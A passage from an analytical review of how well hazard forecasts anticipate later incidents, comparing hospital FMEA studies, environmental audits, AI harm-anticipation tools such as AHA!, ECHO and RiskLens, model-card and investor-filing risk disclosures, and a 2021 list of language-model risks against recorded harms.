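Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer to subtract one from each of the three scores and write the results side by side as a code, so calling the wrong patient becomes 911. Sorting by this code puts the most severe failures first, and only four of the top ten failures by code were also in the top ten by priority number. Sorting by code avoids multiplying the scores, but it lets one extra point of severity outweigh any difference in likelihood, which can't always be right either.

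No formula can fix scores that people disagree about. When the members of the radiotherapy team separately scored 34 draft failures, their scores for half of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one scale. They settled the differences by discussion, but the agreed scores were not necessarily correct.

### FMEA lists compared with incident logs

A list of hazards can be complete even if it ranks them badly. Shebl and colleagues tested completeness using the work of two teams from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009 the teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers found 22 relevant reports in the trust's incident database, and 13 were of types the teams had named. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most common failure in the database, and two involved a prescription for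 the wrong route into the body.

Gilmore and Rowbottom had a similar result, in which the radiotherapy team's list covered 25 of 38 incidents. The 13 it missed included six delays, three problems with appointment times and two occasions when staff failed to take a scheduled image. In another, nobody had told a patient about a change in treatment, and one was a software fault that the manufacturer called unpredictable. The team had mostly discussed what staff might do wrong and paid less attention to what they might fail to do. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest asking at each step what ensures that it happens. This takes almost no effort and would probably have caught the omitted antibiotic doses too.

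Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, tested a list of 63 predicted failures in planning a high-precision form of radiotherapy against 33 near misses that staff had reported. The list covered 20 of the near misses and missed 13, or 39%. The paper reports that FMEA missed 17% of failures because it divides the 13 by 76, a total that includes 43 failures the team had imagined but nobody had reported.

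All three comparisons relied on existing services, and in the antibiotic study the incidents had happened before the teams met. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a forecast. A German radiotherapy department already had a list of 23 failures before it spent 15 months collecting reports. Of the 37 relevant reports that described an adverse event or a near miss, 22 matched the list.

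| Study | Process | Incidents the list covered | Coverage | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two hospital antibiotics | 13 of 22 | 59% | 39–77% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 25 of 38 | 66% | 50–79% |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning high-precision radiotherapy | 20 of 33 | 61% | 44–75% |
| Kornek and colleagues | General radiotherapy | 22 of 37 | 59% | 43–74% |

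The wide intervals suggest that the close agreement around 60% is partly luck. They also treat every incident as independent, which is clearly wrong for the German department. There, 14 of the 22 matching events were the same failure, a missing or faulty outline of an organ that the radiation should spare. Excluding that failure, the list covered only 8 of the other 23 events. A forecaster who names one very common failure can score well on coverage while missing most of the different ways things go wrong.

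Incident logs also miss much of what happened. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports picked up 1% of prescribing errors. At the UK cancer centre, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports and doctors filed none directly. If doctors rarely report their own mistakes, the log will omit most of them, whether or not the team foresaw them, so true coverage could be higher or lower than the table shows.

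Most of the incidents were minor. None of the antibiotic reports recorded more than minor harm, and at the cancer centre four of the 38 incidents were minor radiation incidents and the rest were near misses or departures from procedure. Some evidence suggests that FMEA does better with serious failures. The failures that Yang and colleagues' team missed were less severe on average than the ones it named, and the German list covered five of six adverse events. But six events is a very small sample, and when Kornek and colleagues used the reports to add 16 failures to the list, the new ones had priority numbers about as high as the original 23. They had set aside reports with trivial effects, which may explain why their result differs from Yang and colleagues'.

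False alarms are even harder to count. Twelve of the 23 failures on the German list never appeared in a report. Eight of the 23 were scored as likely to happen once a year or less, so 15 months was a short test for them. The department's checks may have prevented others, or staff may not have reported them.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Incident logs show only the omissions that have already caused trouble, but comparing two independent lists gives a rough idea of the rest. The two antibiotic teams divided the process into similar steps and listed 50 possible failures each. Only 17 failures were on both lists, so together the teams had found 83. They also scored the failures very differently, so the trust's priorities would have depended on which team it asked.

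Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, a method known as capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In this case, the second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found 34% of all failures, then its own 50 must be 34% of the total:

estimated total = 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

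With 83 found, about 64 remained that neither team had seen.

This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that a failure found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team, but some failures are more obvious than others. Suppose there were really 260 failures, 60 of them obvious and 200 obscure, and that each team had a 50% chance of noticing each obvious one and a 10% chance of noticing each obscure one. On average, each team would find 30 obvious and 20 obscure failures, or 50 in total, and the two teams would have 15 obvious and 2 obscure failures in common, or 17 in total. The hospital teams produced these same numbers, yet the formula's estimate would be 113 failures too low.

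Failures that neither team could notice do not affect the formula's result. Omitted doses may have been close to such failures, since both teams left them out even though they were the most frequently reported problem.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same reasoning to a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five staff used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks in six hours. A similar group used a quicker method built on "what if" questions and found 61 in two hours. Each group found fewer than half of the risks the other found, and the researchers estimated a total of about 190 risks.

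That estimate depends heavily on when two differently worded risks count as the same. The researchers counted a partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches in full would lower the total to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260. Strict matching raises the estimate, so it can offset some of the bias from shared blind spots, but nobody knows by how much.

Both warfarin groups largely missed the risks that arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors. Earlier investigations and interviews had indicated that these were the most serious risks. Both groups worked from the same diagram, which showed only the tasks under the clinic's own control. The right outcome code for these omissions is "outside the scope of the assessment", since the scope had been set before either group met.

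A second team is still useful. In the antibiotic study, it added 33 failures to the 50 that one team had found. But if both teams start from the same diagram, neither is likely to notice what is missing from it.

### Why environmental audits find fewer surprises

The British auditors found six unpredicted impacts in 28 projects, while the radiotherapy team missed 13 incidents in a single service. The two kinds of audit use different definitions of a correct prediction, so these counts can't show whether planners forecast better than hospital staff.

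One broad heading in an environmental statement can cover many events. The parking trouble at Hinkley Point counts as foreseen if the forecast is "the project will affect traffic in nearby villages", but as missed if the forecast has to mention workers who avoid the park-and-ride. Similarly, a one-line hospital list that read "a patient may not receive the right drug at the right time" would have covered every omitted dose, but the team would have learned nothing about where to look.

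Where a study starts also affects which omissions it counts. Auditors of impact statements mostly start from the predictions and check what became of each one, so they count an unpredicted effect only if someone notices it along the way. The FMEA studies start from a log of incidents and compare it with the team's list, so they count every logged incident that the team left out.

Environmental assessors therefore seem good at naming broad types of harm but much worse at predicting how large the harm will be. FMEA teams try to name specific failures and miss a substantial share of them. Anyone comparing forecasts of AI hazards would have to set the level of detail in advance, or the team with the broadest categories would score best.

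### Working processes and unbuilt systems

Unlike anyone assessing a project at the proposal stage, the hospital teams could watch the process, ask the people who carried it out and consult old records. The physicist who led the lung radiotherapy analysis identified the first 34 failures from earlier risk assessments and personal knowledge of the service. Because many of the centre's safeguards were already in place, Gilmore and Rowbottom say that a new service would need a more detailed analysis than theirs.

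New projects also lack a record of what is normal. Brown, Arciszewski and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility of Fish Population Monitoring and Forecast Trigger Development*, studied the planned refurbishment of a large hydroelectric station. Four consecutive years of fish samples were too few to set meaningful warning levels, and assessors of new projects usually collect only one or two years of samples. Brown and colleagues expect changes to existing projects to be easier to assess, because earlier data should exist. Similarly, a city replacing one fraud model with another should have earlier data, but a city buying its first has to use another organization's records.

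Hospitals use failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) on some processes before they start. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes eight analyses in a Finnish children's department, four of which covered new processes. A team of three spent three hours on a new electronic record system for intensive care and listed seven possible failures. Across all eight analyses, the teams found 59 failures and planned 52 corrective actions. Seven other proposed analyses never took place because staff had no time. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies usually recommend corrections but seldom report whether failures became rarer, so there is little evidence on how well such early lists perform.

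An AI proposal is also at a disadvantage because the team cannot divide an untrained model into steps as it can the human work. The team can chart who sees a welfare flag and who decides what to do about it, and can ask at each step what happens if the person does nothing, but the model may appear on the chart as a single box marked "gives a wrong score". The radiotherapy team had one entry of this kind, "planner produces undeliverable plan", which covered many different causes. It could leave the entry broad because the centre already had automatic checks and questionnaires for specific planning errors. Those checks do not yet exist for an unbuilt model, and designing them requires the detail that the box leaves out. A team with only a proposal should therefore expect an equally specific list to cover less than the roughly 60% achieved by people who knew their process well.

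## Experiments in anticipating harms

Several research groups have built tools to help teams foresee an AI system's harms before building it. To test a tool, the researchers usually give people or a language model a short description of a system and ask what could go wrong. The participants have no working system to observe, so these experiments resemble the proposal stage more closely than the hospital studies did. But some of the systems are imaginary, and nobody followed the real ones to see what harm they did.

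### Asking what each error would mean for each person

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe a tool of that name, which is short for "Anticipating Harms of AI". It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the people and organisations that the system could affect. As an example for it to follow, the researchers wrote a list for a hiring system, which included the applicant and the hiring manager but also other applicants and the applicant's family.
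2. The tool sets up a table with a row for each of these stakeholders and a column for each way the system could go wrong. The columns combine four two-way choices: a false positive or a false negative, a single error or a repeated one, an error that is severe or of unstated severity, and a question that names a particular harm or leaves it open. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 columns.
3. For each cell, the tool writes the start of a short story, or vignette, addressed to the reader. In one, the reader is a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and has to explain how this might do harm.
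4. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, write three endings for each vignette, and GPT-3 writes another three.

Like FMEA, this method goes through failures one by one, but it also asks what the same failure would mean for different people.

Buçinca and colleagues tested their method for anticipating harms on five imaginary AI systems for screening job applicants, assessing loans, moderating online content, checking workplace emails for toxic language and diagnosing disease. GPT-3 and 98 crowdworkers produced 4,113 answers about possible harms. The researchers judged only 7% of these meaningless, though they had already rejected and replaced about 40% of the crowdworkers' first attempts.

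The answers varied sensibly with the setting. Answers about hiring and loans mostly described lost money and opportunities, while answers about the two systems that policed speech more often described damaged reputations and legal trouble. For most of the systems, false positives and false negatives also led to different kinds of harm. Making the error severe or repeated had no detectable effect, perhaps because the change in wording was so slight ("a post" became "posts"). But when a vignette mentioned financial strain, the answers contained more financial harms, so a team that writes its own worries into a vignette will tend to see them repeated in the answers.

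GPT-3 and the crowd together covered more categories of harm than either did alone. For content moderation, the crowd's answers fell into an average of 13.9 categories per stakeholder, GPT-3's into 12.9, and the combined answers into 18.5. These averages imply that GPT-3 found about 60% of the crowd's categories, whereas one antibiotic team found only 34% of the other's failures. The categories are broad, however, so two quite different consequences for the same person can count as one. The combined set also contained twice as many answers, so some of the improvement may come from asking more often. The researchers did not compare the combined set with six answers per vignette from a single source.

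Nine people who work on or study responsible AI then brainstormed harms before looking at the tool's output. All nine found sensible harms in the output that they thought they would have missed, such as the stress on human content moderators. This is fair evidence that the tool can help a team think of more harms, but nobody checked whether the additional harms were likely. One participant imagined telling executives about 700 issues to get a bigger legal budget, although the number of generated sentences doesn't measure risk. Another worried that teams would spend their time filtering the list, which seems likely with 820 answers for one system.

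AHA! also covers only harms from errors, though Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that malicious use and intended use can cause harm too. In their pilot, some vignettes did not make clear how people would use the system's output, and both GPT-3 and the crowd responded by describing problematic uses. The researchers wanted consequences, so they specified the use, for example by saying that the email checker would notify the employee's manager. The use may be just as unsettled in a real proposal, and descriptions of problematic uses could then be the most valuable answers.

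### Choosing harms from a list

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) wrote similar vignettes but varied the source of the error, such as unrepresentative training data or use in a setting the system was not designed for. They combined five sources with four stakeholders and two systems, one for diagnosis and one for hiring, to make 40 vignettes. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students, mostly of computer science and other technical subjects, judged two vignettes each and chose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT answered all 40 vignettes.

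For patients, "diminished health and well-being" came first or tied for first whatever the source of the error. The researchers tested whether the source affected the choice of harms for each of the eight combinations of system and stakeholder, and found strong evidence of an effect in only one, concerning marginalised groups of patients. Four more passed a lenient 10% threshold, which about one in eight tests would pass by chance. Each vignette had only about 16 answers, so a larger study might find more differences.

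The list limits what ECHO can show, because students could not name a harm that was missing from it and the researchers had removed effects on society as a whole. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for vignettes that contained no violence. Tantalaki and colleagues fairly describe the results as perceptions, since the study does not show whether unrepresentative data would cause the harms that students associated with it.

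### What language models left out

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compares the harms that language models generate with those reported in the news. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 17,590 articles from January 2020 to June 2023 that mentioned negative effects of AI. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise these effects and to write a separate, neutral description of each technology. They then gave 514 of the descriptions to four models, which generated a one-sentence negative effect for each.

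GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had only the description and an instruction. The other two, GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, had extra training on 32,035 pairs of descriptions and effects from the same collection. Allaham and Diakopoulos used software to group the effects in the news into ten categories, and then sorted the models' answers into them by hand. The largest differences and the gaps were in these five:

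| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3 trained on news | Mistral-7B trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

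GPT-4 left out two of the ten categories: AI-generated content, which covers the difficulty of telling fake images, voices and text from real ones, and the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars and drones. Mistral-7B-Instruct also left out AI-generated content, along with governance problems such as unexplained decisions and missing accountability. Both models wrote about economic effects such as job losses far more often than the press did. GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, which had extra training, covered all ten categories, but 15% of GPT-3's answers and 9% of Mistral-7B's were not negative effects.

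GPT-4's gaps are less serious than they look. The two categories it missed made up only about 16 of the 514 effects in the news sample. Each model gave only one answer per description, so a category could be absent because the model never gave it first. A team would normally ask for many harms, and would now use a much newer model. Models trained on news could also be expected to give answers that resemble the news. The researchers split the pairs of descriptions and effects at random, so one article's description could appear in both the training and the test data with different effects.

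News coverage is a questionable standard for judging a model's predictions. It includes harms that people merely fear, such as the destruction of humanity. Allaham and Diakopoulos also note that their categories lack two harms well known to researchers, alienation and loss of agency, so a model that matched the coverage perfectly would miss them.

They also rated how plausible each answer was and rejected none, so their ratings cannot be used to tell real hazards from false alarms. They called 99% of GPT-4's answers "very plausible", and they called even the suggestion that someone could misuse a brain implant for mind control "somewhat plausible".

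### Looking up what went wrong before

A team can also search for failures of similar systems. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two earlier tools for this. BLIP extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, then summarises and sorts them for researchers. Farsight retrieves incident reports that resemble the prompt a developer is writing for an AI application, and generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms that the developer can edit. A researcher could consult BLIP with only an idea, whereas Farsight is for developers who are already writing prompts and so are past the proposal stage.

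Tang and colleagues' own tool, RiskLens, ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a new product. GPT-4o first classifies the product and the incidents by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The tool then calculates a score for each incident:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Here each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 otherwise, s measures how similar their descriptions are, and b is a constant. The βs are weights, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A match on the type of technology adds 1.178 to the total, while a match on how people interact with the system adds 0.489. The researchers fitted these weights to relevance ratings by GPT-4o, so the score predicts the relevance rating GPT-4o would give an incident, not the probability that the incident will happen again.

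For a digital wallet called Fryda, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. A simple search for similar text returned a dispute about the images used to train Adobe Firefly. The Character AI case is more useful to someone designing a wallet, even though it comes from a different field.

Across 246 such comparisons, GPT-4o judged RiskLens's suggestion more relevant 86% of the time. The researchers then tested the ranking, which they had fitted to data up to October 2024, on 150 products from the following twenty months. GPT-4o preferred its suggestions in 85% of those comparisons, although the share of products classified as autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%. This is good evidence that the ranking did not quickly go out of date. But GPT-4o had also classified the features and supplied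 the ratings. One of the researchers agreed with its judgement on 86% of 50 sampled pairs, which gives some reassurance about relevance. No one checked whether any of the products went on to cause the suggested harm.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience to sketch how they would assess a product's risks, then use RiskLens and revise the sketch. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including confidence. No independent expert rated the plans, and there was no control group, so the participants might have improved their plans just by thinking for longer. One participant said that reading the incidents made a judgement feel "more defensible". That is useful in a meeting, but greater confidence doesn't show that a team's judgements are more accurate.

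Tools of this kind can also only remind a team of failures that someone has already reported, but the harms most likely to end up as "not imagined" are those nobody has reported.

### Why computer scientists seldom try

For *That's important, but...*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, from doctoral students to full professors. They generally considered unintended consequences important but did not actively look for them in their own work. The interviewees had no established method for this, and academic incentives favored publishing quickly.

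Do and colleagues also point out that "unintended" does not mean "unanticipated". A developer can expect a side effect without wanting it, so calling a harm unintended is no reason to code it as "not imagined".

Researchers at companies face similar pressures. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 of them and found that a culture of speed, their relationship with product teams, misconceptions about societal impact and a lack of support affected whether they considered it. With these researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing, they designed an assessment template, which 15 interns at a large American technology company tried for a week. The trial could test whether the interns found the template usable and useful, but a week is far too short to learn whether they had foreseen the right harms.

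Requiring assessments does not ensure their quality. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Deng and colleagues cite a review of the resulting statements that found their quality uneven.

### Tools that people like and tools that work

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications about 27 tools and found that most evaluations focused on usability, or how easily the intended users could work with the tool. Few examined effectiveness, which the paper defines as how far using the tool causes the desired outcome in a particular setting. An impact-assessment template could therefore be popular and easy to use without helping anyone foresee more harms.

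The review is limited evidence about forecasting. Berman and colleagues searched for tools in late 2022 and chose the 27 for variety, so the sample is not representative. Only four tools were for the problem-formulation or design stage, and many of the others were for testing finished models. But the later evaluations of ECHO and RiskLens have the same gap, because they measured perceived harms, relevance and users' opinions.

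Berman and colleagues suggest learning from medicine and education, where researchers often compare people who received an intervention with similar people who did not. They warn that such comparisons are harder for AI tools, because the software may change during a trial and many goals, such as fairness, are difficult to measure. Success is easier to measure in hazard forecasting, where coverage and false alarms provide at least a rough measure.

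### A test with frozen proposals

A better test would build on the blind trial outlined for Saxena and colleagues' grids. Organisations could supply real grant applications, tenders and internal project plans, with the text fixed before anyone had trained a model. Researchers would randomly assign assessors to use a tool, an ordinary checklist or only the proposal, with equal time for each. In *Beyond Templates*, a plan for doctoral research, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) argues that practitioners' ideas of harm also depend on their experience, their employer and the media, so each method would need assessors from varied backgrounds.

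Each assessor might submit only 20 hazards, so that no one could win by listing hundreds, and state who would suffer what harm, by when and with what probability. Two years after launch, investigators who had not seen the forecasts would search complaints, audits and court records and interview the people affected. Relying on news reports would favour assessors who predict the harms that journalists tend to cover. Scorers who did not know which method each assessor had used would then match harms to forecasts, using rules written at the start.

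The scorers should also compare each forecast with the harms from a different project. If a forecast covers 50% of its own project's harms and 45% of another's, the assessor has learned little from the proposal. ECHO's results suggest this could easily happen, since "patients' health may suffer" was a common answer for almost any fault in a diagnostic system.

The forecasts would be harder to score if developers used them to prevent harms. Researchers could keep the forecasts from the developers, but withholding a serious warning would be wrong. They would have to pass on serious warnings and score those hazards separately, using whatever evidence the developers' own tests provided.

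The study would also need to be large. If one method covers 50% of harms and another covers 40%, researchers would need about 390 harms for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten harms per project, that is about 40 projects per method, and more if harms in the same project tend to have a common cause. Having different assessors apply every method to the same projects would reduce the number of projects needed.

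Testing forecasters on old proposals whose outcomes are already known would be much quicker, but the test would be unfair if the forecaster is a language model trained on later news. A 2026 model given Amsterdam's 2019 plan for Smart Check may have been trained on the 2025 articles about the system's bias, so it could repeat the outcome and appear to have predicted it. Removing the city's name might not help, because other details could identify the project. Even if they did not, the model would have learned from later scandals what tends to go wrong with welfare algorithms. Human assessors have the same problem, and telling them to forget what they know is unlikely to work.

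Researchers could instead choose a model whose training data ended before the date of the proposal, and cut off its access to the web. They would need to check that any later fine-tuning had not added newer information. This would be a fair test of the old model, but a poor result would be weak evidence about current ones.

To test current models, researchers need new proposals and have to wait until the harms are known. They should save the forecasts, the instructions and the exact version of the model on the day of the test. By the end of the wait, developers will have released better models, and researchers could reuse the proposals to test those models only if the outcomes had stayed out of their training data.

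## Lists of risks compared with recorded incidents

Comparing already published warnings with harms that have already happened is quicker than running a trial with new proposals. Records of these harms usually come from a database such as the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case for editors to review. Most cases are backed by news reports.

Few of the published warnings date from the proposal stage. Developers describe a model's risks after training it, and companies warn investors about systems they already sell. Both know more by then than they could have learned from a proposal, though many are not trying to list every hazard.

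### What developers and researchers warn about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' warnings, researchers' warnings and recorded harms. The developers' warnings came from model cards, the documentation that accompanies models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The researchers' warnings came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which contained 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. The harms were the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025.

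Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The 9,668 cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risk. GPT-4o extracted these and sorted them, along with the incidents, into the repository's seven domains.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
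|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40%, including system failures | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

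Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap for malicious use is large for developers but only five points for researchers, and some of that smaller gap may come from the sorting. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it classified 32 of the 967 risks as malicious use when human coders had put them elsewhere. If it did the same with incidents, it would have inflated the 22% figure.

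These percentages measure how often each risk is mentioned relative to the others, not how thoroughly it is covered. If a list has 100 warnings, four of them about fraud, adding 100 warnings about bias cuts fraud's share to 2%, even though the list still covers the same frauds. Copying also affects the shares. Of the cards' risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and Rao and colleagues counted every repeat, so the developers' column partly shows which warnings people copy.

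Even if each type of risk made up the same share of the lists as of the recorded incidents, that would not show foresight. About a quarter of the incidents were system failures, including one in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. A developer who writes that a model "makes mistakes" has not foreseen that accident. One model card for a text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", and scammers have since used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Whether the warning covers the scam depends on how much detail the scorer requires. Auditors of environmental statements had the same difficulty.

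Measuring coverage would require matching each model's card with the incidents that model later caused. Rao and colleagues compared the collections only as a whole, and many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their cards. The collections also cover different technology, because language models make up 62% of Hugging Face while the incidents involve every kind of AI.

### What companies told investors

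*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to measuring coverage because it matches warnings to incidents by company and date. The warnings come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which registered companies must describe their "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from both before and after the incident. Two language models sorted the incidents and warnings into the MIT repository's 24 types of risk, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100.

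A company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 852 incidents (44.8%), only afterwards for another 99, and neither before nor after for 950. In one of those 950, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes. The figure was only 2% for what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to the information people rely on, to democratic processes and to the distribution of power. The percentages drop to 62% and 1% if disclosures made only after the incident are excluded.

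Some of that difference could arise because companies with many system failures also disclose more risks of every kind. To check, Allmendinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. The shuffled data gave 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms. So companies did only slightly better on system failures than expected from their general disclosure habits, and much worse on social harms.

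Matching by the seven broad domains instead of the 24 types still left 42% of incidents with no corresponding disclosure before or after the incident. Even when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match, 26% had none.

But a risk left out of a filing may still have been obvious to the company. Google's staff could have predicted the effect on Turkish news outlets exactly, and the company could still have left it out because it did not expect investors to lose money. Amazon had disclosed the type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company that size. These omissions could therefore be "foreseen but not acted on" or "outside the scope of the assessment" as easily as "not imagined", and nobody can tell which from the filings.

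Disclosure can also make companies seem to have foreseen more than they did. Two people checked 94 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after they happened, and agreed that the filing described the harm in 89 of them. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Tesla had disclosed the type of risk before 93% of its incidents, which is unsurprising because it sells driver-assistance software and crashes are a known risk of driving.

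Companies have since added many more warnings. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harm, or their lawyers may have made AI a standard item in disclosures after ChatGPT's release. Distinguishing these explanations would also require counting warnings that were not followed by incidents, but the study starts from incidents and so leaves those warnings out.

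### Harms that arise when people use AI

Developers' warnings are mostly about what a model does. De Miguel Velazquez reports that 69% of recorded harms arise in people's interactions with AI, while under 10% of safety evaluations in 2024 examined such interactions. The 69% comes from a 2024 study by De Miguel Velazquez and colleagues. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study used language models to sort 639 incident reports.

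Testing the model alone is not enough. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, call the model's error ordinary and blame the severity of the outcome on the procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before the armed response. A test of the detector would have measured only how often it raised false alarms, but an assessor with just the proposal could have asked who checks an alarm and what happens to the student in the meantime.

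Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm occurred more often alongside problems of deployment, governance and misuse than alongside model defects. They call their findings about causes provisional because their coders agreed only moderately on the causes.

This is fairly good news for assessors at the proposal stage, who can already ask about users and procedures. But 69% is not the share of harms they could have foreseen, because people also use systems in ways that no proposal mentions.

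The figure also depends heavily on the sample and the coding. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their matched incidents by the same three layers but got very different shares: about 58% arose from the system's capabilities, 25% from interaction and 17% from wider effects on society. Their sample contains only companies that file with US regulators, which may explain part of the difference. The coding also depends on what coders blame, so the school incident belongs under capabilities if they focus on the detector's mistake, and under interaction if they focus on the response. An assessment that covers only the model is clearly incomplete, but how much it leaves out is uncertain.

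Findings also differ on who is harmed. According to Li and colleagues, the 2024 study found that most incidents harmed the person using the system and that most harms were not malicious. They read 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people who had not used the system, and that 198 (40%) involved malicious use. They attribute the difference to generative AI, although they also coded the incidents by hand instead of using a language model. A team that plans to generate images or voices should therefore consider harm to the people its system could depict, as well as to its customers.

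De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, propose that before building anything, a team could ask what kind of system the workers want. They surveyed 202 workers about the traits AI should have for particular tasks, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative. They matched 214 workplace incidents to these tasks, then asked whether the system had shown the opposite of the trait workers wanted and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. By this measure, a mismatch caused 83% of the incidents.

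That percentage probably overstates how much the survey could predict. Workers often wanted a system to be "precise" and got one that was "basic", and almost any error can be described as a lack of precision. The study also has no comparison group of systems that caused no incident, so a team cannot know how often a mismatch is harmless. But asking workers takes little effort, and they may mention requirements that developers had not considered.

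### A list from 2021 as a forecast

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks in six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), about a year before ChatGPT's release. They could study existing language models, so they knew more than a team with only a proposal. But few people were using chatbots yet, so the list is a reasonable test of whether experts can foresee how people will use a technology. Some of the risks were already established, so only the anticipated ones count as forecasts.

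All six areas now have recorded incidents. The table shows some of the risks they named and what later records contain.

| Risk named in 2021 | Later records |
|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% of incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison, though many involved fake images, voices or video |
| Harm from false information, for example in law or medicine | Several cases in which people presented AI-invented material in court |
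| Leaks of private information | About 7% of incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison, across all kinds of AI |
| Overreliance on systems that seem human | Few incidents by count, including the death of a teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot |
| Damage to creative work | Disputes over the use of AI output in place of human artists |
| Environmental harm | Almost none in Li and colleagues' 499 incidents |

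This is good coverage for a list of 21 items, but the items are broad and have no probabilities or dates, so few of them could turn out to be wrong. The lack of environmental incidents doesn't show that the warning about environmental harm was wrong, because data centres use electricity every day without any single event that a journalist would report as an incident.

The list was less useful for predicting how often each harm would occur. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents involving fraud and false information has risen since 2022, while the share involving failures of capability or robustness has fallen. Time magazine reports that malicious use grew eightfold from 2022 to 2025. A city or company that had worked through the 21 risks in 2021 would have known that fraud was a risk, but not how quickly it would grow.

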